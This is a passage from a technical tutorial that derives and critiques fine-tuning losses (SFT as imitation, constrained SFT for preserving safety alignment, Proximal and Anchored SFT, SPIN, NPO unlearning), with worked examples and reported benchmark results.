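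We now have a minimum over policies and a maximum over rewards. Wang and colleagues swap their order, which turns the problem into

$$\min_r \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[f^*(-r)\big] + \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big) \Big\}$$

The inner maximization is the RLHF problem, whose solution we already know. Its maximum value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which was 1.03 in the earlier example with three responses. Since each reward has a known optimal policy, we can write the reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, as DPO does, and search over policies instead.

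The last step is to choose total variation as the divergence. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and Wang and colleagues take its conjugate to be $f^*(t) = t$. The expression in braces becomes $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] + \beta \log Z(x)$. When we substitute for $r$, the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel, leaving

$$\min_\pi \; -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

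This is the SFT loss, multiplied by β, plus a constant. The reference model's log-probability is a fixed number, so it shifts the value of the loss without affecting the gradient. In DPO, the reference model sits inside the function σ and determines how strongly each pair counts. Wang and colleagues conclude that nothing in SFT restrains the model from moving away from its starting point.

### Where the penalty went

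The conjugate of total variation equals $t$ only when $t$ lies between −½ and ½. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) gives this range in the table from which Wang and colleagues took their conjugates. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) restricts the reward to that range when it uses total variation. Wang and colleagues omit the restriction and then insert a log-ratio, which has no upper or lower limit.

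Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing here, so the restriction means that any two responses to the prompt can differ in reward by at most 1. Training could then change their relative probability by a factor of at most $\exp(1/\beta)$, so the proper total-variation problem does keep the policy near the reference.

For example, suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and the expert chooses the first 90% of the time. The SFT optimum is 90% for any value of β. With β = 1, the optimum of the original problem is 73%, because beyond that point the KL penalty grows faster than the total variation shrinks. The two optima agree only if β is below about 0.46.

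The difference is much greater in typical SFT data, where each prompt has a single example. The SFT loss keeps falling until that example has a probability of 1. With the restriction and β = 0.1, if an example has a log-probability of −120 under the reference model, training would raise it only to about −110, so the model would hardly learn the example.

Without the restriction, $f^*(t) = t$ belongs to a different "divergence", which is zero when two distributions are identical and infinite otherwise. If the policy differs from the expert at all, we can make the separating score as large as we like. Since any mismatch is penalized infinitely, a finite KL penalty has no effect on the solution. SFT is thus a special case of matching the expert exactly, however large the finite KL penalty. The derivation does not show that SFT matches the expert under total variation with a KL penalty.

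### What the initial reward can tell us

Wang and colleagues also assume that the reward at the start of training is the same for every response to a prompt. This is harmless for SFT because the reference model is the best policy for a constant reward. The constant, which they call $V(s_0)$, then cancels from the loss.

They also use this constant to explain training, arguing that SFT brings an arbitrary initial reward into a reasonable range. As evidence, they calculate $V(s_0)$ from the model's raw scores for the first token of the response and show that it rises quickly, then levels off within about 150 steps. But adding 5 to every raw score raises this estimate by 5 and leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the estimate isn't a property of the policy and the SFT loss doesn't constrain it. They also ran DPO from early checkpoints, and performance followed the same trend. This suggests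 that a short SFT stage may be enough, whatever happens to $V(s_0)$.

### Does the result say more than the formula?

The SFT loss has no reference term. Subtracting $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the log-probability adds a constant to the loss, and one could add a constant to any loss.

The derivation of DPO showed that any policy, even one produced by a random change to the weights, is optimal for an implicit reward, so this property is not special to SFT. The more important question is whether SFT's implicit reward captures what the people who wrote the examples wanted. It would if they chose their responses as an optimal policy does, starting from the reference model's probabilities and weighing reward against a KL penalty for departing from them, but human writers don't work like that. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly notes that IQ-Learn's reward is consistent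 with the learned policy by construction, but that this does not identify it as the true reward.

Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the reward is meaningful. They split the dialogue dataset UltraChat-200K into four parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B on each. They then used the models' raw scores to rank steps in solutions to mathematics problems, on the theory that these scores estimate future reward. The four rankings were almost identical. But all four models started from Llama-3-8B, so they would probably have agreed anyway. The test also didn't check whether highly ranked steps led to correct answers.

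In another experiment, however, Wang and colleagues found that the two objectives conflict. They divided the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between the two losses. The first three DPO stages brought the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3%, and the SFT stage after each one cut it to about 5%. The win rate did not recover in the fourth DPO stage. Two losses can share a form of reward and still change it in different directions, so you can't tell much from the shared form about how the stages interact.

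The derivation is more useful for finding new losses. A different divergence has a different conjugate, and the log-ratio may then affect the gradient.

### Results after a later DPO stage

Because the penalty is missing, Wang and colleagues recommend lowering the SFT learning rate. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraChat-200K, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01. They reduced the SFT learning rate from the usual $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral, and kept the DPO settings the same.

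They also tried losses from two other divergences. If $u$ is the log-ratio plus $V(s_0)$, with β set to 1, training maximises these quantities on the examples:

$$\text{Pearson } \chi^2: \; u - \tfrac{1}{4}u^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Squared Hellinger}: \; \frac{u}{1+u}$$

The Pearson loss has a finite target, $u = 2$. If $V(s_0)$ is zero, training stops raising an example's probability once it is 7.4 times what it was under the reference model. The Hellinger loss never stops, but its push falls to a ninth of its initial strength by the time $u$ goes from 0 to 2. (Its formula holds only for $u$ above −1, another limit that a log-ratio can break.)

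The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | SFT stage | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary loss, usual learning rate | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary loss, lower learning rate | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Pearson | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Squared Hellinger | 4.8% | 19.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary loss, usual learning rate | 5.7% | 15.6% |
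| Mistral-7B | Ordinary loss, lower learning rate | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Pearson | 6.2% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Squared Hellinger | 6.5% | 23.6% |

The rise from 15.6% to 21.5% is the largest effect of the learning rate on DPO, and it appears only after the second stage. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the same change raised Mistral's score after DPO from 11.7% to 21.6%. But with SimPO, a preference loss that has no reference model, Mistral's Arena-Hard score fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

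These results don't show that a missing KL penalty was the problem. A lower learning rate shortens every step, including useful ones, but does not pull the model back toward the base, as a KL penalty would. Wang and colleagues did not report how far the models had moved from the base. The baselines were the SimPO team's public checkpoints, so differences in training code could also account for part of the gain.

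The new losses did slightly worse than ordinary SFT before DPO and slightly better after it. Their gains over the lower learning rate were only 0.2 to 2.1 points, so repeated runs would be valuable. The theory behind the Pearson loss is also shaky. The full derivation lets $V(s_0)$ take its best value for each prompt. If a prompt has only one example, that value cancels the squared term and leaves ordinary SFT. The restraint therefore depends on how one sets $V(s_0)$, and Wang and colleagues estimate it from the raw scores, which the probabilities don't determine.

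### Other ways to restrain SFT

Three other methods from 2025 also restrain SFT, but none of them derives from the log-ratio reward. Dynamic and Anchored SFT come from a different reading of SFT as reinforcement learning, and Proximal SFT borrows a device from PPO. (The token-wise constrained loss of Qi and colleagues does use the log-ratio, one token at a time.)

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). They too describe an implicit reward in SFT, but they mean something else by it. Imagine that the model writes its own responses and earns a reward only when one matches the example exactly. To reproduce the SFT gradient, that reward would have to be $1/\pi(y \mid x)$, which is enormous for an unlikely example. They consider this a cause of poor generalisation and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability:

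$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\, \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the weight as a constant.

The huge reward is less of a problem than it looks, because the model would write that example with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which on average cancels the reward's factor of $1/\pi(y \mid x)$. SFT also doesn't sample responses. DFT clearly reduces how much the model learns from unlikely tokens. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient on its logit has size $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT. At a probability of 1%, DFT reduces the gradient from 0.99 to 0.0099, while at 90% it falls only from 0.10 to 0.09.

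DFT also has a different optimum from SFT. If 60% of examples continue a text with one word and 40% with another, SFT learns those proportions, while DFT moves all the probability to the first word and has no reference model to prevent this.

DFT was tested mainly on mathematics, where the gains were large. Five models were trained on 100,000 worked solutions, and accuracy was averaged over five benchmarks. DFT had a higher average than SFT for every model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.0% to 6.3% with SFT and to 11.0% with DFT.

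Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT drifted far from the base model when they trained it on medical questions. They added a forward-KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \big]$$

Here $s$ is the text before each token, and they set λ to 0.05. This restores a gradient from the reference model, but as a separate term that they chose to add. With 10,000 training examples, average accuracy was:

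| Method | Medical questions, Llama-2-7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0% | 28.8% |

The KL penalty made a large difference to DFT on medical questions. It mattered less in mathematics, where DFT without the penalty was slightly ahead with 30,000 examples, by 27.7% to 27.2%. The third row, SFT with a KL term, is the most direct test of the idea that SFT suffers from lacking one. Adding the term barely helped in mathematics. On medical questions, it wiped out SFT's gain and left the model slightly less accurate than before fine-tuning. However, these scores were measured right after fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues saw most of their gains after DPO.

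The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger-scale use of Anchored SFT, to train a model with 744 billion parameters and a penalty weight of 0.1. The developers simplified the penalty so that it depends only on the probability of the example's own token. For a token whose probability has risen from $p_{\text{ref}}$ to $p$, DFT pushes upwards with strength $p$ and the penalty pushes back with strength $0.1(1 - p_{\text{ref}}/p)$. The penalty's strength is always below 0.1, so it can never stop the rise of a token that already has a probability above 10%.

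Proximal SFT, which Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, introduced, limits how fast probabilities can grow. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \min\left( \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; 1+\epsilon \right) \right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the model. (The original formula also has a lower limit, but it never takes effect.) With ε = 0.28, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability is 28% higher than in the copy. The ratio resembles the one in DPO's implicit reward, but the copy moves with the model. After 20 new copies, an unlikely token could be about 140 times as probable as at the start. Zhu, Xie and colleagues chose a moving copy deliberately, because a fixed one limits how much the model can learn from the examples.

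They trained two models on long mathematical solutions and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and seven others:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 59.9 | 20.1 | 52.7 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 34.5 | 49.3 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 35.9 | 59.3 |

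Proximal SFT scored about a point lower in mathematics and higher elsewhere, though most of that advantage came from one instruction-following test. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT again did not help. When the researchers continued with reinforcement learning on mathematics, the models that had started with Proximal SFT overtook the others, by 53.3 to 52.4 with Qwen and 41.8 to 40.5 with Llama. The DPO experiments showed the same pattern, in which the model that scored lower after the first stage scored higher at the end.

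## What loss follows when there are only examples to imitate?

DPO needs a rejected response for each preferred one, but many fine-tuning datasets contain only good examples. One solution is to compare each example with the average of what the reference model might have written, which leads to a loss called constrained SFT. Another is to use the model's own responses as the rejected ones, as in self-play fine-tuning. Both methods put the log-ratio inside a logistic function, as DPO does, so the reference model affects the gradient, unlike in ordinary SFT.

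Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed constrained SFT for companies that let customers fine-tune a model after its safety training. The safety-trained model, which they call the aligned model, is the reference. If $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right]$$

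Each position in the response has its own β. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, because they had found that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. The derivation treats one position at a time, so we can drop the subscript on β.

### A value for each token

The derivation starts from an objective for the next token alone:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[V(s,z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

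Here $V(s,z)$ is the value of the text after adding the token $z$. The objective comes from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which used it to steer a frozen model while it writes. There, $V$ is the average reward of the finished response if the reference model writes the rest.

This is the RLHF problem with tokens in place of responses, so the solution has the same form:

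$$\pi^*(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, \exp\big(V(s,z)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)}$$

The sum $Z(s)$ now covers only the vocabulary, so a computer could calculate it if it knew $V$.

The token objective is not quite equivalent to RLHF. In the earlier example with three responses, B and C shared a first word, after which the reference model wrote B 60% of the time and C 40%. Their rewards were 1 and 2, so the average reward after that word is 1.4. With β = 1, the token objective gives the word a probability of 80.2%, compared with 82.1% under the RLHF optimum. The RLHF policy gives the word more probability because it will also favour C at the next step, whereas the token objective averages the reward over the reference model's continuations. Mudgal and colleagues describe the token version as more restrictive than the objective for whole responses.

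Qi and colleagues label $V$ as the optimal policy's value function, although the objective they start from uses the aligned model's. The label doesn't affect the loss, because the next step replaces $V$ with a log-ratio, exactly as in DPO:

$$V(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

### Comparing an example with an average

DPO would now compare the values of a preferred and a rejected response. Qi and colleagues instead assume that the example's token $y$ is probably better than an average draw from the aligned model. They define the probability that it is an improvement as

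$$P(y \text{ is an improvement}) = \sigma\Big( V(s,y) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[V(s,z)\big] \Big)$$

Customers presumably fine-tune on examples that they prefer to the model's current output, so it is reasonable for the formula to treat those examples as improvements. But it treats every example this way, so if a customer supplies harmful answers, they count as improvements on the aligned model's refusals.

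It also differs from the Bradley–Terry probability that the example's token beats a random draw from the aligned model, which would average the probabilities rather than the values. Suppose half of the aligned model's tokens are worth 10 less than the example's token and half are worth 2 more. The average gap is 4, which gives a probability of 98%. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 56%. Averaging the values first simplifies the algebra, but I know of no evidence that it describes preferences better.

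When we substitute the expression for $V$, the two $\beta \log Z(s)$ terms cancel, leaving

$$P = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right)$$

The KL term appears because, as we saw earlier, averaging the log-ratio over the reference model's responses gives minus the forward KL, $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The 2024 preprint by Qi and colleagues reverses the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the version published at ICLR 2025 has the same slip. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) subtract the same kind of average in a derivation for preference pairs and get the forward KL.

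The slip does no damage, because the next step is to drop the term. A KL divergence is never negative in either direction, and σ rises with its input, so

$$P \ge \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} \right)$$

If we replace $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and take the negative logarithm, we get the loss, up to the factor of 2/β. Constrained SFT therefore maximises a lower bound on the probability that the examples are improvements.

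The lower bound, which drops the KL term, is a better training objective than the expression it approximates. Qi and colleagues treat the KL term as a constant, but DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained wherever it appears. Doing that here would put $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ inside σ with a plus sign, so the loss would fall as the policy moved away from the reference model. Training could then make the loss arbitrarily small by driving the probability of any token other than the target towards zero.

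### From cross-entropy to a one-sided penalty

Let $R$ be the example token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the aligned model. The loss for that token is then

$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\big(1 + R^{-\beta}\big)$$

As β approaches zero, this loss approaches $-\log R$ plus a constant. The aligned model's probability is fixed, so the limit is the cross-entropy loss plus another constant. The later tokens of a response, which have β = 0.1, are therefore trained with something close to ordinary SFT.

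As β grows, the loss approaches zero for $R$ above 1 and $-2\log R$ for $R$ below 1. This one-sided penalty applies when the policy makes an example's token less probable than before, but it does not reward making the token more probable.

To see how β moves the optimum between these extremes, suppose the aligned model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two possible tokens, while the examples use each half the time.

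| Loss | Best probability of the second token |
|---|---|
| SFT (the limit of small β) | 50% |
| Constrained SFT, β = 0.1 | 47% |
| Constrained SFT, β = 0.5 | 38% |
| Constrained SFT, β = 2 | 22% |
| The limit of large β | 10% |

Here, as desired, a larger β keeps the best policy closer to the aligned model, and the best policy approaches that model as β grows without bound.

Qi and colleagues prove this limit in general in their Theorem 3, assuming that every token in the vocabulary occurs in the data after every context. In the proof, a loss of zero means that no token in the data has become less probable. If every token is in the data, then none has become less probable, and since the probabilities sum to 1, none can have become more probable either.

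Real fine-tuning data are different, since most contexts occur once, followed by a single token. Suppose the examples above contain only the second token. In the limit of large β, the loss is zero for every probability of that token from 10% to 100%. With any finite β, the loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 100%, just as in SFT. The first token's probability can fall to zero, because the token isn't in the data and the loss sets no lower limit on its probability.

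This matters for safety training. If the answers to harmful requests in a customer's examples begin with "Sure", the large-β penalty keeps "Sure" from becoming less probable, but not the opening words of a refusal. Because a network shares its weights across similar contexts, examples that continue similar texts differently will compete to some extent, but a dataset of only harmful answers has no refusals to compete with them.

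### How the gradient fades

Since the optimum for a single example is the same as in SFT, any restraint must come from how slowly training approaches it. The gradient for each token is the SFT gradient multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + R^{\beta}}$$

This is DPO's gradient weight, except that one token's implicit reward replaces the margin and a factor of 2 makes the weight equal to 1 at the start.

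| Policy's probability ÷ aligned model's | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

The loss mainly holds back tokens to which the aligned model gave low probability. With β = 2, a token that starts at 50% keeps a weight of at least 0.4, because its probability can at most double. A token that starts at 0.1% has a weight of only 0.02 by the time it reaches 1%. This is useful if the token is the first word of a harmful answer, which a safety-trained model rarely writes. It's less useful if a customer wants every answer to begin in an unusual format, because the loss holds back those tokens in the same way.

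The weight never reaches zero or changes sign, so every example keeps pushing its token's probability upwards. Suppose a token stays rare throughout training and each update changes only that token's score. With β = 2, making the token ten times as probable takes about 11 times as many steps as in SFT, and making it a hundred times as probable takes about 540 times as many. With β = 0.1, the hundredfold rise takes only about 14% more steps than in SFT. A β of 2 therefore strongly limits the rise in a short run, but training for longer or raising the learning rate can still push the probability higher.

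The weight rises above 1 only when a token in an example has become less probable than it was under the aligned model. That token then recovers faster than it would under SFT, but this helps only tokens that occur in the data.

At the start of training, the policy equals the aligned model, so every weight is 1 and the gradient is the same as in SFT. The early steps can therefore do damage before the loss begins to restrain the policy. To avoid this, Qi and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and their safety results depend partly on this warmup.

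The method requires little extra computation. It needs one number from the aligned model for each token of the training data, and a developer can compute these numbers once and store them. On three datasets, training took 5% to 7% longer than with SFT.

Other losses limit the gradient more abruptly, as Proximal SFT does with its cutoff. Trust-Region SFT, from *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), clips the gradient for tokens whose probability under the current model is below a threshold. This makes large updates less likely without a reference model, but once a token's probability rises above the threshold, training continues as in ordinary SFT.

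### Using the model's own answers as the rejected ones

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as DPO does, but nobody has to compare responses to create them. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) take a model that has already had SFT and let it answer the prompts in its own training data. They treat the model's answers as the rejected responses and the examples in the dataset as the preferred ones.

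They derive the loss as a game. A scoring function $f$ tries to give the dataset's responses higher scores than the model's. The next model then tries to earn high scores, with a KL penalty for leaving the current model $\pi_k$. This is the RLHF problem once more, and its solution is proportional to $\pi_k \exp(f/\beta)$. If we require that solution to be a language model $\pi$, then $f$ must be β times the log-ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_k$, up to a constant. Substituting this into the logistic loss for $f$ gives

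$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_k(y' \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

where $y$ comes from the dataset and $y'$ from $\pi_k$. After each round, the new model becomes the reference and writes a fresh set of rejected answers.

In SPIN, the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, not its total distance from the original model. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the data, which is also the aim of SFT. SPIN would be a poor choice for protecting a safety-trained model from harmful examples, because it would treat the model's own refusals as rejected answers and directly lower their probability.

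The theory also raises a question about β. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, Chen and colleagues show that each round produces

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, one round takes the model to the data's distribution. With β = 5, each round closes a fifth of the gap, measured in log-probability ratios. With β = 0.1, a round moves the model by ten times the gap, so it overshoots. For example, if the model gives two responses probabilities of 50% and 50%, and the data's are 60% and 40%, the first round moves the model to 98% and 2%. The second drives the first response's probability almost to zero. The process converges only if β is above 0.5.

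Chen and colleagues say that their method converges naturally, but they raised β from 0.1 in the first three rounds to 5 in the last. Their scores still improved steadily. Each round made only two passes over the data at a very low learning rate, so each probably stopped far short of the exact optimum. If so, stopping early did much to keep the model near the reference, which was the purpose of the KL penalty.

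They started with Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B trained on UltraChat, and used 50,000 of its prompts. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 |
| Another pass of SFT on UltraChat | 57.2 |
| DPO on 62,000 extra pairs, rated by GPT-4 | 61.3 |
| SPIN, one round | 60.8 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 62.1 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.2 |

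The comparison with more SFT is the most informative because both methods used the same source of examples. Much of the improvement came on two tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.8% to 39.0%, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 43.7 to 54.9. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. An OpenAI model had written the UltraChat dialogues used as the "human" side of the game, so SPIN was learning to tell a smaller model's answers from a larger one's.

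*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) argues that as SPIN's generated responses become like the real ones, the average margin between them vanishes for every policy, so any policy is optimal and training becomes unstable. The average margin does vanish, but SPIN's logistic loss also rises when individual margins spread out around zero, so with enough data the current model is still the unique best policy. With few samples, noise could easily outweigh this weak effect. *SPACE* (2025) gives real and generated responses separate terms in the loss, so it doesn't rely on the margin between them, and proves that training with this loss converges stably to the data's distribution.

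### Adding a KL term instead

A developer could also leave the SFT loss alone and add a penalty, $\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, at each position. With the forward KL, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(z \mid s) + \lambda\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)}{1 + \lambda}$$

The best policy is a mixture of the examples and the reference model, the same policy that SFT would learn if we added λ samples from the reference model for every example. Suppose a context has a single example, a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.1%. With λ = 1, the best probability is about 50%. If training overshoots to 60%, the example pushes the token's score up with a strength of 0.4 and the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.6, so the probability falls again. Constrained SFT has no point above which the probability falls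 back, and given enough steps it would take the token to 100%.

The added term also depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary. If the opening word of a refusal falls from 95% to 1%, that word alone adds 4.3 to the forward KL, even if no example contains it. The drop affects constrained SFT only indirectly, through the rise in probability of whichever token the example does contain. However, computing the added term requires the reference model's whole distribution at each position, rather than one stored number.

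On the first step, both approaches have the same gradient as SFT, because the gradient of a KL penalty is zero when the two models are identical. Neither can directly restrain the model on prompts missing from the data used to compute the penalty. If a customer's examples are all database queries, for instance, a penalty computed on them cannot directly protect the model's refusal of dangerous requests.

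An added term can deal with this because it doesn't have to be computed on the customer's data. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) computes the KL on a separate set of safety prompts, on the grounds that the full distribution holds more information about safe behaviour than the words of one refusal. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) concentrates the penalty on tokens that matter for safety and adds it to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 3. In both methods, someone has to decide in advance what to protect.

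The Proximal SFT experiments by Zhu and colleagues compare a built-in limit with an added penalty directly. The difference was largest on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 | 78.1 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after an initial SFT stage | 55.1 | 33.1 |

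The built-in limit preserved far more of this ability than the penalty did. The penalty had a weight of 0.5, and a larger weight might have preserved more of it while reducing what the models learned about mathematics.

The last row shows the weakness of a limit that only slows movement. The model lost the ability during an initial stage of ordinary SFT, and Proximal SFT then kept the model near a copy that had already lost it. Constrained SFT uses a fixed reference, but it would probably have the same problem if its early steps went too far, because its gradient shrinks when the probability of an example's token has risen too high but never reverses to lower it.

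## What losses follow from bad examples or single ratings?

A developer may also have only text that a model should stop producing. Privacy laws in the EU and California let people ask for their data to be deleted, and a model may have memorised copyrighted books or information useful for building weapons. Removing the effect of such text is called *unlearning*. The ideal result is the model that would have existed without the text in its training data, but retraining from scratch usually costs too much. Developers instead fine-tune the existing model using the unwanted text, the *forget set*, often with a *retain set* of material it should still know.

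### Half of the DPO loss

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat each text in the forget set as a rejected response that has no preferred partner. They delete the preferred response's term from the DPO margin, which amounts to imagining a preferred response whose probability never changes. If $R$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model (here the model before unlearning), the loss is

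$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log R)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + R^{\beta})\big]$$

Constrained SFT, the loss that Qi and colleagues derived for good examples, has the same form as Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), but with $R^{-\beta}$ in place of $R^{\beta}$ and with $R$ referring to a single token.

When β is small, $R^\beta$ is close to $1 + \beta \log R$, and the loss for one response becomes

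$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log R$$

The first term and the reference model's probability inside $R$ are constants, so only $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is left to minimise. This is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. Minimising it is an older unlearning method called gradient ascent, because each step follows the gradient that increases the SFT loss.

For larger β, the NPO gradient is the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ multiplied by

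$$w = \frac{2R^{\beta}}{1+R^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the response becomes improbable. Under gradient ascent it is always 1.

### Why gradient ascent ruins a model

Gradient ascent reverses the direction of SFT's push on a token's score but keeps its strength, which is $1-p$ for a token with probability $p$. A token at 90% gets a push of 0.1, while a token that has fallen to 0.1% gets a push of 0.999, so the push is strongest on text that the model has almost stopped producing. Because the same weights produce all the model's text, these unnecessary updates damage the model's other outputs.

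NPO's weight counteracts this. Suppose that every step at full strength lowers a response's log-probability by 1, and that β is 0.1.

| Fall in log-probability | NPO weight at that point | Steps with gradient ascent | Steps with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | 760 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | 110,000 |

For an answer of 50 tokens, a fall of 50 in log-probability means that each token's probability drops, on average, to about 37% of its former value. NPO reaches that point in a reasonable number of steps and then almost stops. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier with nearly unrelated inputs. The distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

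The NPO loss is never negative and reaches zero only when $R$ is zero, so training can always keep lowering it. It also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Developers usually add the ordinary SFT loss on the retain set, which at least gives the model examples of normal answers.

### The TOFU experiments

The standard test of unlearning uses invented facts. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, a second model fine-tuned without the removed ones shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

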